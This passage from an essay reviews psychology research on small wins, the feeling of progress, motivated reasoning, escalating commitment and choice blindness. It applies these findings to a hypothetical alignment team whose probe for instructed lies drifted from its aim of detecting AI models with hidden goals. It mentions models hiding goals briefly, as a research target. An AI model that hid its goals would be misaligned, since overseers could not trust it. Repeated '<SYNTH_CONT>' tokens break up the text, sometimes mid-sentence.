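There is even less evidence about scientists. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism explains why scientists ignore results that conflict with their favoured theories. They cite historical and observational work for this, but they did not track what any scientist attended to, and they leave the link to other biases to future research. None of the studies above ran a direct test. In such a test, researchers would get an open question, half of them would also be offered a narrower version that is easy to start on, and all of them would work for several weeks. Each researcher would then say which question the results answered, and so would judges who had seen only the original question and the results.

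## Experiments and diary studies on the feeling of progress

The chess players gave up looking for a shorter win after a few seconds. A research team has to keep going for months, and it does so partly because the work seems to be moving forward. The classifier team had that feeling most weeks, as its probe improved from 81% to 96%. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this feeling closely, but mostly in people whose goal was already settled, so they have rarely examined whether it was the right goal.

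### The case for small wins

*Small Wins* (Weick, 1984) gives the classic argument for working in modest steps. Weick thought people describe social problems such as crime and hunger on such a large scale that nobody can think clearly about them. He relied on the Yerkes-Dodson law, which holds that people perform better as they become more aroused, but only up to a point, and that this point comes sooner on difficult tasks. Calling a problem enormous raises arousal. That helps people who already know what to do, but people who don't know fall back on the first responses they learned and miss signs that the situation is new.

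Karl Weick recommended aiming for a *small win*, "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". When William Ruckelshaus became the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency in the early 1970s, his job was to clean up the whole environment. He found an obscure 80-year-old law that let him act on water pollution, and on the agency's first day he announced lawsuits against five large cities. This early success made later ones easier. Small wins also reduce the work lost to interruptions. Somebody who loses count near the end of a thousand sheets of paper may have to recount 999 of them, but stacking the sheets in hundreds leaves at most 108 things to recount (nine stacks and 99 loose sheets).

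Weick supports these claims with examples and other people's findings but ran no test of his own. He concedes that the evidence is mixed on whether arousal narrows attention. Still, his advice is sensible and close to what Polya and Turner recommend for hard problems in mathematics and alignment.

Weick also describes, with approval, something very like the classifier team's mistake. He writes that small wins often start out as solutions, and that people then define the problem as whatever limited condition the solution can completely cure. The wins also do not add up to a goal fixed in advance. People can arrange them in hindsight into a consistent line of development, but he warns against mistaking that story for a plan.

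For a social reformer this may not matter much, because any move away from a bad state of affairs is worth having. Ruckelshaus could not have forgotten that the air was still dirty. It matters more when the aim is to detect hidden goals, because a team can perfect a classifier of instructed lies without getting any closer to that aim. Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, is more pessimistic about organisations in general, arguing that they mostly act without reflection and then create problems and successes to justify what they did.

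Weick also compares small wins to miniature experiments that test people's assumptions about where they will meet resistance. The classifier team, for example, could have spent a week testing a bridging assumption by checking whether the probe also responds to a model that is only playing a role, and a bad result would have been as useful as a good one.

### What the diaries recorded

*The Power of Small Wins* describes a study in which Amabile and Kramer asked people on creative project teams to fill in a diary form at the end of every working day. They collected nearly 12,000 diaries from 238 people on 26 teams in seven companies, according to the interview in the American Management Association's *The Worth of Small Wins*. People rated their own feelings, motivation and performance, and those of their colleagues, and described one event from the day that stood out and was relevant to the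 project.

Progress was by far the most prominent event on people's best days, and setbacks were the most prominent on their worst. In an extract in Time's *The Best Way to Motivate People*, Amabile and Kramer report that even a minor step forward could lift people's spirits far more than they had expected, and that a minor step back could lower them in the same way. *How Small Wins Unleash Creativity*, an article about the study, reports that setbacks did more harm than progress did good.

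The findings come from one set of diaries, in which each person reported both the day's event and their mood. A cheerful programmer may be more likely to describe an ordinary afternoon as a step forward, so mood probably has some influence on reported progress. The researchers also collected separate data on performance.

The wording of the form is the more serious limit here. Diarists were asked about events relevant to "the project", on the assumption that the project stayed the same. A diarist who had drifted onto an easier problem would have reported good days, and the analysis would have counted them as progress. The classifier team's diaries would have shown rising spirits and many small steps, and no reader could have told from them that the project had changed in its first weeks.

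The diaries show how unpleasant it is to stay on a hard problem. If setbacks hurt more than progress helps, a researcher who fails most weeks will feel worse day to day, and a neighbouring problem that offers regular success will look attractive for reasons unrelated to its merits. Bad weeks don't reliably drive people away, though, because people sometimes put more effort into a failing course of action, which psychologists call *escalating commitment*.

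### Free stamps on a coffee card

People can also respond to progress that never happened. Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006), in *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected*, studied the *goal gradient*, a tendency to speed up as a goal gets closer. They used coffee shop reward cards, on which anyone can count the stamps, because, as Urminsky told Chicago Booth, "A lot of times it's unclear how much progress we've made with each step."

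In one experiment, some customers got a coffee card with ten empty spaces, and others got one with twelve spaces, two of them already stamped as a bonus. Both groups had to buy ten coffees to earn a free one. According to Columbia Business School, the customers with the bonus stamps filled their cards in a median of 10 days, compared with 15 days for the others.

The proposed explanation is that effort depends on the share of the original distance that remains. At the start, someone with the ordinary card has 100% of the distance left, and someone with the bonus card has 83% (10/12). After five coffees, they have 50% and 42% left. The person with the bonus card always seems a little further along, although both have the same number of coffees left to buy.

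The evidence that people speed up as they near a goal is broader than the evidence that an illusion of progress has the same effect. In their paper on emergency doctors, KC, Staats and colleagues cite two other studies in which health workers sped up near the end of a shift. Those studies support the goal gradient but don't test whether false progress works as well as real progress.

The bonus stamps made the coffee drinkers think they were closer to a free coffee than they were, but they did want the coffee, and they got it. In research too, a measure of progress can motivate people without tracking how far they have to go. The classifier team's accuracy score worked like a stamp card. At 96% it looked nearly full because the scale ended at 100%, but reaching 100% would have solved only the substitute problem and brought the team no closer to solving the target problem. Kivetz and his colleagues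 chose coffee cards to avoid uncertainty about what each step achieves. On an open research problem that uncertainty is normal, and researchers find it hard to resist a number that seems to remove it.

### When insight is a good sign

A sudden solution brings a sharper feeling than a rising score does, and people often take the Aha! moment as a sign that they are right. On puzzles, they usually are. *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments in which people solved verbal or visual puzzles and said whether each solution came by insight or by step-by-step analysis. Insight solutions were more accurate on average in all four. Big Think's *‘A-ha!’ Moments vs. Analysis* reports that 93.7% of insight solutions and 78.3% of analytic solutions were correct, with 15 seconds allowed per problem.

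Salvi had thought that trust in insight might be a fallacy, since people tell stories about the insights that worked and forget the others. Her team explains the greater accuracy of insight solutions by proposing that an insight reaches awareness only when the unconscious work is complete, whereas someone reasoning step by step can run short of time and guess. The errors fit this explanation, because wrong answers were more common relative to timeouts when people worked by analysis. But the participants labelled their own solutions, and they may have been readier to call an answer an insight if it looked obviously right.

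Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) list five studies, including Salvi's, in which solutions that came with a feeling of insight were more often correct. The related feeling of being very close to a solution can mislead. Janet Metcalfe found in 1986 that people often reported it while giving a plausible wrong answer.

This is evidence that a feeling of success can be informative, but the evidence concerns whether people have solved a puzzle the experimenter chose for them. A researcher working on a substitute problem may have a genuine insight and be right about the substitute.

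### When the feeling spreads

In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) tested whether insight into one thing can make people believe another. They showed 300 people factual statements in which one word was scrambled, and asked how true each statement was. Indiana Public Media's *How Eureka Moments Can Warp Our Judgement* gives the example "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Unscrambling "lithium" teaches a person nothing new about metals.

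People rated statements as more true when they had solved the statements' anagrams, even if the statements were false. The effect was larger when they reported an Aha! moment, with a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations, which is medium-sized by psychologists' standards. The researchers had registered their prediction in advance.

Some of the difference could instead arise because people unscramble a statement's missing word more easily when they already half believe the statement. A follow-up, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), replaced the facts with beliefs that are hard to prove either way, such as "people's core qualities are fixed". The first experiment and its direct replication had 3,000 participants in total. People rated these beliefs truer when they had solved the anagram and felt the Aha!. Largely the same researchers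 ran both studies, so an independent replication would still be welcome.

The insight in these experiments was correct, as one would expect from Salvi's results, because "lithium" is the solution to the anagram. People's mistake was to carry their confidence from the puzzle to the claim beside it. The classifier team was similarly right to be pleased that the probe could separate the statements, but it wrote its paper about hidden goals while it was still pleased. The anagram experiments can't show whether the feeling spreads this way over months, between two problems that the person has plenty of time to compare.

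### Doctors who choose the easier patient

People under pressure also shift towards work they can finish. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017) examined two years of records from the emergency department of a large American hospital, covering over 90,000 visits. Doctors there choose their next patient from a queue on a screen, after a nurse has graded how serious each case is. For each additional patient a doctor was already treating, the odds that they next chose an easy case rose by 18%.

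Easy patients leave sooner, so in the short run the choice looks productive. To study the longer run, the researchers estimated how strongly a heavy workload pushed each doctor towards easy cases, and split the doctors into two halves by the strength of that tendency. The half with the stronger tendency took 5.6% longer per patient, after allowing for the difficulty of the cases. The comparison can't show whether the habit or the slowness came first, since doctors who are already slow have more reason to choose easy cases. The version that KC and colleagues published in 2020 draws on more than 230,000 visits over six years. Its abstract still links the habit to lower output, after adjusting for the complexity of the work, and to slower learning.

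Choosing easy work first can be rational. Treating the quickest case first shortens the average wait, and *Psychology of task management* sets out conditions in which a rational person would clear small tasks before turning to a large one. The doctors also knew which patients they were putting off, and those patients stayed on the screen until somebody treated them, whereas researchers have no such reminder of a neglected question.

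Nobody asked the doctors how they felt, so the link to a feeling of progress rests on a laboratory study in the same paper. In that study, 232 people copied out a page of text, and half of them also had to count certain words in a song as they copied. Everyone then chose between an easy and a hard version of a word task. Of those who counted, 14.4% chose the hard version, compared with 38.8% of the others.

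The 2017 draft attributed this result to the good feeling of having finished a task, and found no support for a sense of progress as the cause. The 2020 abstract instead attributes it to fatigue and a sense of progress. The draft's own data fit poorly with the idea that good feelings draw people to easy work, because the people with the extra work felt less good about what they had done, and reported less progress, than those who more often chose the hard version.

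There is another reason to set the laboratory study aside. Francesca Gino, one of the four authors, was responsible for collecting and analysing its data, and in June 2023 the researchers behind the blog Data Colada alleged fraud in four other papers of hers. The other three authors say they never had the raw data, according to Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators record where the data in their joint papers came from. Fortune (2023) reported that she was on administrative leave from Harvard Business School and that her lawyers disputed an accusation of discrepancies in the data. The journal's page for the task-selection paper carries no retraction notice, and Gino had no part in the hospital study. The hospital records can therefore support the claim that busy professionals turn to easier cases, but they don't show why.

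### What a run of wins should do to confidence

If success comes much more easily on the substitute problem than on the target, a researcher who keeps succeeding has some reason to suspect that she is working on the substitute. The alignment researcher John Wentworth bases a story about two researchers on a similar contrast. A calculation shows how strong the suspicion should be, though all its numbers are assumptions that nobody has measured for real projects.

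Suppose a researcher in a typical week has a win with probability 0.8 if she is working on the substitute problem and 0.2 if she is working on the target. Before the week starts, the chance that she has already swapped is 30%. Imagine 1,000 researchers in this position. Of the 300 who have swapped, 240 have a win that week. Of the 700 who have not, 140 do. So among the 380 with something to celebrate, 240 have swapped:

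P(swapped, given a win) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

A failed week leaves 60 of the 300 and 560 of the 700, which lowers the chance of a swap to about 10%.

If the weeks are independent, each win multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds start at 3 to 7, so after three wins they are 3 × 64 to 7, or 192 to 7, a probability of about 96%. By then, the researcher is probably surer than ever that the project is on track.

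The inference is fragile, and small changes to the assumptions weaken it a great deal.

| Assumption | Chance of a swap after one win | After three wins |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 63% | 96% |
| The target is as likely as not to be just as easy as the substitute | 41% | 46% |
| The second and third wins follow automatically from the first | 63% | 63% |
| The chance of a swap was only 5% at the start | 17% | 77% |

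The second row of the table covers skill and luck. The researcher may be unusually good, or the target may be easier than it looked. If there is an even chance that she would also win 80% of her weeks on the target, no number of wins will raise the probability of a swap above 46%, because a long run of wins is just as likely on an easy target as on a substitute. A researcher who treated all success as suspicious would abandon problems that were going well for good reasons.

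The classifier team's situation is probably closest to the third row. The team's improvements all came from the same 1,000 statements, and once the first probe had worked, choosing better layers and cleaning the labels were likely to help. Two months of progress therefore gave the team little more evidence, in either direction, than the first success had.

Wins also stop being informative when the researcher decides on Friday what counts as that week's win. She can then have one nearly every week on either problem, so the two probabilities are close and a win hardly changes the odds. This is a real danger if Weick is right that people define the problem to fit the solution they have. A researcher can avoid it by writing down in advance a result she could get only by making progress on the target. For the classifier team, that might have been a probe that caught a model hiding a goal of its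 own. The team had no such model to test, so after two months it would have recorded no wins of that kind.

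## Experiments on motivated reasoning and commitment to a working agenda

A run of successes also gives a team something to lose, which may lead its members to weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*. Most experiments on it concern health scares and politics, and psychologists still disagree about how much of the effect comes from wanting a conclusion and how much from already believing it.

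### Why a wanted conclusion needs a reason

Most later work on motivated reasoning starts from the account Kunda gave in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people accept a conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. Their search for that case is biased, because wanting a conclusion brings some memories and rules of inference to mind more readily than others. They feel objective because they do not notice that the opposite wish would have led them to different memories, and perhaps to the opposite conclusion.

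Nobody on the classifier team would have accepted its makers' hopes as evidence that a probe detects hidden goals. But someone who wanted the bridging assumptions to be true could defend them by pointing to the same similarities that had made each change to the question look small.

Kunda describes an experiment by Ginossar and Trope (1987) in which a wish seemed to bring a neglected rule to mind. A witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green, and people must judge how likely that is. Suppose that 15% of the cars in town are green and that the witness is right 80% of the time. Then

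P(green, given the testimony) = (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 41%.

When a witness says the car in an accident was green, people estimating the chance that it was green typically ignore how common green cars are. When Ginossar and Trope asked participants to answer as the lawyer for the green car company, they did consider this, and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. Kunda concedes that the role may simply have made people think harder. People can also argue a client's case without believing it, so the experiment is weak evidence about what participants sincerely believed.

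Another of her examples is closer to research. People had to decide how many athletic competitions to watch before predicting the season's rankings. Only those who expected watching to be hard work invoked the principle that several results predict better than one. They took it to mean that predictions improve steeply with each extra competition, so a few would be enough, though the principle seems like a reason to watch more.

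A research project contains far more of these choices than a puzzle does, and many can be defended either way. Jussim (2016) points out that researchers can reach invalid conclusions merely by interpreting their data selectively, even if they disclose every failed study and dropped condition.

The classifier team's label corrections show how this could happen. At 81% accuracy, the probe gets 162 of the 200 test statements right and 38 wrong. If the team rereads the 38 misses, decides that four of the labels were mistaken, and corrects them, accuracy rises to 166 out of 200, or 83%, and the team can defend every correction. If it had also reread the 162 successes and found the same share of bad labels, about 17 successes would have become misses, and accuracy would have fallen to about 75%. Mislabelled statements are probably more common among the misses, so the true gap between the two accuracies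 would be smaller, but correcting labels only among the misses can never lower accuracy.

### How much evidence people ask for

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) tested this kind of one-sided checking with a fake medical test. They told participants that a strip of paper would react with their saliva to show whether they were susceptible to pancreatic disorders later in life. The strip was ordinary yellow paper and could not change colour. Half the participants believed that an unchanged strip was good news, and the other half believed it was bad news. Each participant had up to five minutes alone with the strip.

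Everyday Psych's *Facts* recounts that most people in the good-news group dipped the strip once, saw no change and waited for the researcher. People in the bad-news group put it on their tongues, shook it, blew on it and dipped it again, up to 12 times. Some pocketed spare strips to use at home. The bad-news group also took longer to decide the test was finished and rated it as less accurate. In another of the three experiments, people needed less information to conclude that a dislikeable student was the less intelligent of two students than that he was the more intelligent.

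Dipping the strip again is sensible. The bias is in the difference between the groups, since both were looking at the same piece of paper.

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) found a similar difference in how people judge research. They showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one concluding that it deters crime and one concluding that it does not. Kunda reports that people criticised the sample size, lack of controls or other methods of whichever study contradicted them, and ended up holding their original views more strongly. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found the same pattern with arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants argued against the arguments that contradicted their views and uncritically accepted those that supported them.

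Motivated reasoning has limits. In a study by Sherman and Kunda, people read that caffeine sped up or slowed the progress of a serious disease. Those who had reason to dislike the conclusion listed fewer strengths in the research and rated its methods as less sound, but they still recognised that some parts of the method were better than others. A researcher who judges her own work this way could list its weaknesses accurately but think each one less serious than an outsider would.

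### Whether skill makes it worse

Researchers are better at handling evidence than most people, which may not help. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that wishes can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are sometimes prone to this too. He and his colleagues published the best-known test of a related idea in 2017. They gave about 1,100 Americans a small table of results and asked what it showed. In one version the table concerned a skin cream:

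| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Kahan and colleagues asked people to judge from a table of results whether a skin cream worked. In the table, 75% of users improved (223 of 298), compared with 84% of non-users (107 of 128), so people did better without the cream. It could still look effective because 223 was the largest number. In another version, the same numbers described crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. People with more numerical skill did better on the skin cream version. On the handgun version, skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics, so the most skilled partisans disagreed the most. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their ability selectively, to protect what they already believe.

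This finding, known as *motivated numeracy*, has not replicated well. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the study on a large scale, with criteria for success fixed in advance, and did not find good evidence for it. Their participants favoured answers that suited their politics, but this bias did not grow steadily with numerical skill. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. These studies give little reason to think that clever people are more prone to motivated reasoning than others, and no sign that they are less prone to it.

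### Commitment to work in progress

Unlike those participants, some of the people in Barry Staw's classic experiment (1976) were judging the results of their own decision. Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive who allocates research money to a company's two divisions. Half the students first chose one division to fund, and the others were told that a predecessor had made that choice. The students then learned that the chosen division had done well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two.

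Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money, while the other three groups gave the previously chosen division about $8 million to $9 million. Staw explained that people put in more to justify their original decision, and the experiment is the standard demonstration of escalating commitment.

After a good report, students who had chosen a division gave it hardly more money than students who had inherited the choice. This counts against the explanation that they probably thought it the better division and went on thinking so after one bad report, because they should then have favoured it after a good report too. Sleesman and colleagues (2012) later combined the research on escalation in a meta-analysis and found that personal responsibility for the first decision was one of the factors associated with further investment.

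In Staw's experiment, having made the original decision affected students' choices after bad news. The classifier team's probe was doing well, so the team may have had no bad news to explain away. The pressure to do so would come when a colleague asked what the 96% has to do with hidden goals, because a good answer could show that the team had spent two successful months on the wrong problem.

In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) consider it plausible that people are most prone to motivated reasoning when a conclusion bears on their identity, though they want more research on whether it happens when identity is not threatened. If so, a researcher known for her work on probes would be more at risk than a student who spent one summer on them.

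*Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* (Betini, Avgar and Fryxell, 2017) describes a study by Ian Mitroff, who interviewed 42 scientists before the first Apollo moon landing and for three and a half years afterwards. Many had published conjectures about the moon that the missions would test. Those whose colleagues had named them as the most attached to their theories did not change their views, even against overwhelming evidence. However, colleagues may have named them because they were known never to change their minds. The interviews also cannot show whether these scientists held on to their views out of pride or honest conviction.

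### Seventy teams and one question

A better test of scientists is to give many of them the same data and see whether their answers follow their opinions. Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data from many countries and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams' answers ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive effects, and their expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted what they found. Breznau and colleagues also recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained.

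In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reached a different conclusion from the same experiment. The organisers had asked the researchers for their position on immigration policy before they began. Borjas and Breznau compared those positions with the results of 158 researchers in 71 teams, who had estimated 1,253 statistical models. Teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes, and teams against it found more negative ones.

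The working-paper version, Borjas and Breznau's *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, also proposes an explanation. Participants had scored one another's methods, and teams with strong views in either direction received lower scores. Their lower-rated models helped produce the extreme estimates. Borjas and Breznau conclude that ideology works through choices of research design, much as Kunda's account would predict.

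The reported effect of researchers' ideology on their findings has not held up well. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but traced them to a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. With the error corrected, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, argues that the original study may inadvertently have shown no detectable bias.

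Four teams could matter this much because, for testing the effect of opinions, the study's 1,253 models amount to closer to 71 cases. Each team contributed about 18 models, which presumably shared most of its decisions, and only some teams held strong views. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate bias, so the non-significant result does not establish the blog's stronger claim.

Whatever the outcome of that dispute, competent teams reached opposite answers from the same data. Research therefore offers the freedom that Kunda's account requires. The experiment understates that freedom because the organisers fixed both the question and the data, whereas the classifier team chose its own. The evidence that researchers' wishes push them in one direction within that freedom is weak.

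### The same behaviour without a wish

Several of these results could arise from expectation alone, without any preference for a particular outcome. *Stop Fooling Yourself!* (Born, 2024) describes an experiment in which 157 veterinary students scored the social behaviour of pigs in two videos. They believed that the pigs in one video came from an especially sociable breed, but both videos showed the same pigs, with one video flipped left to right and slightly altered in brightness. The students recorded more friendly behaviour and less hostile behaviour from the supposedly sociable pigs, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Nobody had given them a reason to prefer that result.

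Expectations can also make it reasonable to treat two studies differently. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that her probe works, and somebody is about to test it. She thinks 60% of such tests are sound and give the right verdict, while 40% are flawed and might as well toss a coin. Out of 1,000 imagined cases, the flawed tests produce 200 unfavourable verdicts and 200 favourable ones. The sound tests produce 60 unfavourable verdicts, because the probe fails in 100 cases, and 540 favourable ones. So

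P(test is flawed, given an unfavourable verdict) = 200 / 260 ≈ 77%,

P(test is flawed, given a favourable verdict) = 200 / 740 ≈ 27%.

She should suspect the unfavourable test almost three times as strongly as the favourable one, whether or not she cares about the probe. Someone who was only 50% sure would give either test a 40% chance of being wrong. The bad-news group in the saliva experiment may have reasoned similarly, since people who feel healthy have some grounds to doubt a test that indicates they are not.

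The unfavourable verdict should still lower her confidence from 90% to 69%, and a later favourable one should bring it back to 90%. Lord and colleagues' participants instead became more extreme after seeing mixed evidence. This can happen when people count a belief twice, using it to dismiss the unwelcome study and then treating the welcome one as independent support. A surprising result is also a reason to suspect a hidden mistake, but not to think that the sample was too small, because anyone can judge that without knowing the result.

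Edwards and Smith (1996) explain the closer scrutiny of unwelcome arguments by people's prior beliefs, and Kunda accepted that many of the early experiments could be explained the same way. She also suggested that a wish might only determine which question people ask themselves, which would make it hard to separate the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs. People tend to look for examples that fit the idea they are testing, so someone who hopes to be outgoing asks "Am I outgoing?", remembers parties, and concludes that she is. A team that asks each week whether its probe detects deception will likewise keep finding cases in which it does.

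### Designs that separate wanting from believing

Kunda's caffeine study shows one way to separate motivated reasoning from the effect of prior beliefs. People read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women, and women who consumed a lot of it were less convinced than women who consumed little. If this were only because heavy consumers already thought caffeine harmless, men who consumed a lot should also have been more sceptical than other men, but they were not. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the risk as mild, so the extra doubt appeared only when readers faced a serious risk themselves.

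Random assignment is stronger still, because it makes prior beliefs equal on average across groups. Researchers can then give people opposite interests in the same evidence, or give them the same interest and vary which way the evidence points. Measuring beliefs beforehand also helps, though Hutmacher and colleagues still list how to identify motivated reasoning among the field's open questions.

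Asking people to be accurate is less useful for telling whether they want a conclusion or just have a strong prior belief. Lord and colleagues (1984) found that telling people to be objective did not change their harsher treatment of unwelcome studies. The harsher treatment disappeared when the researchers asked people what they would have thought of the same study with the opposite result. Someone who wants a conclusion and believes she is being fair could respond this way, but so could someone with a strong prior belief.

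Born knows of no systematic study of whether the bias grows with the strength of the desire for a result, though that measurement would matter most for working scientists. A study of an alignment team could randomly assign each researcher to spend a month improving one of two unproven detectors. Everyone would then judge the same argument, made once for each detector, that its results bear on hidden goals. If people were more lenient towards the detector they had worked on, their earlier opinions could not be the reason, because the detectors were assigned at random.

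The builders might, however, have learned something in that month that justified their confidence. To check this, the experiment would need another group to read the same notes and see the same results without having built anything, like Staw's students who inherited a predecessor's decision. If the builders were more lenient than the readers, that would point to commitment, particularly if their leniency grew when the experimenters attached their names to the published result.

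## Experiments and surveys on seeing bias in one's own work

A researcher who worries that she has swapped her problem for an easier one could ask herself whether she has. Asking is easy, but it helps only if people who have swapped problems answer differently from people who have not.

Suppose again that the chance of a swap is 30%, and that 95% of the researchers still working on their target problem would answer "no". If 80% of those who have swapped would also answer "no", then

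P(swapped, given "no") = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.24 / 0.905 ≈ 27%.

The researcher's sincere "no" lowers the chance of a swap from 30% to 27%. If only 20% of researchers who had swapped would answer "no", it would lower the chance to about 8%. These figures are invented, and the most important one is how often people who have swapped would fail to notice when they looked. To notice, the researcher would have to remember the original question, know why she left it, and judge her own objectivity fairly. Psychologists have found people unreliable at all three, though mostly on matters less important to them than their work.

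### Explanations that sound right

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, people infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible.

One of their examples is a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically had the idea within 45 seconds. When he asked how they had thought of it, one said "It just dawned on me," and a psychology professor described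 a vision of monkeys swinging from trees.

When questioned persistently, slightly less than a third of participants mentioned the swinging cord, and even they may have been guessing. Maier had also shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had played any part.

In one of their own small studies, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Almost four times as many people chose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

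In another experiment, 152 students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a passage describing a messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the effect. Students who had read the scene without the passage predicted much the same when they saw it afterwards. Someone without the readers' experience could therefore have given much the same reports.

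Asking people directly about an influence is not a reliable way to detect it either. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the rate of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Few students mentioned the pairs until the researchers asked about them, and then about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. But for some words nobody reported an influence, while for others the number who reported one was more than twice the number probably affected. A researcher who asks herself whether convenience shaped her project may wrongly conclude that it did, or that it did not.

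Bem and McConnell (1970) ran the experiment that most resembles losing track of a question, and Nisbett and Wilson also describe it. Students who write an essay against their own opinion, believing that they chose to do so, tend to shift towards the position they defended. Bem and McConnell asked such students to recall the opinions they had recorded a week earlier. The students recalled their earlier opinions as the same as their new ones, while a control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. So people can change their minds, misremember what they thought before, and not notice the change. If the classifier team's idea of its question shifted in the same way, its members would remember having always studied deceptive statements.

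That extrapolates from one week and one opinion, and Nisbett and Wilson's broader claim has been criticized. They admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but added that their own predictions had been no better than the participants' reports. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of Nisbett and Bellows's related study found clear evidence that participants did have access to their own processes. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

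*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study do not identify what introspection should be about. A shopper who says that she liked the knit may be correctly describing what she noticed, even if she noticed it only because that pair came last. She lacks the comparison across 52 people that revealed the effect of position.

A member of the classifier team is in a similar position. She can truthfully repeat the team's original reason for studying deception, but she cannot tell by reflection whether that reason would have convinced her as much if deceptive statements had been hard to produce.

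### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Nisbett and Wilson could show only that a group's explanations did not match what had influenced the group. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving false explanations. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

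People immediately noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%). They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked quite different. People with unlimited time to choose did somewhat better, but even the most successful group noticed no more than 27% of the switches as they happened.

Participants who missed the switch then explained a choice they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile when the substituted face was not smiling. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found no difference in confidence, emotion or detail between those explanations and the rest. Johansson and colleagues named the effect *choice blindness*.

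The result also holds for taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the contents of the containers before asking them to taste or smell their choice again. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

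Participants had little reason to care which face or jam they picked, and the experimenters used sleight of hand to swap it. Researchers have reasons for choosing their problem, and nobody else secretly swaps it for them. Even so, the experiments show that a fluent and confident explanation of a choice is poor evidence that the person made that choice.

Of the people who had missed every switch, 84% told the experimenters that they would notice if somebody secretly swapped the faces in such an experiment. A researcher's confidence that she would have noticed a change of problem is about equally weak evidence that she would have.

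People did better when they had something specific to check. The interview after the experiment began with open questions, such as what they thought of the study and whether anything had seemed odd. Only one more detection had emerged by the end of the first questions about oddity. The interviewers then explained the trick to everyone who had not yet noticed it, and anyone who now felt that something had been wrong could pick out the suspicious photographs. These later detections raised the total to at most 26% of trials, about twice the number that people had caught at the time. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the switches immediately if their task had been to look for them.

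A research team can do the equivalent of sorting the photographs by comparing its current question with the original one, but only if it has a record of the original. The classifier team had only its members' memories, and Bem and McConnell's experiment with students showed that people's memories of their own earlier views can be unreliable.

### The bias blind spot

Even a researcher who knows all this may assume that it applies mainly to her colleagues. Psychologists call the tendency to judge oneself less biased than other people the *bias blind spot*. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), asked 24 Stanford students to rate how much they and the average American showed eight well-known biases, such as taking credit for successes and blaming failures on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students' mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

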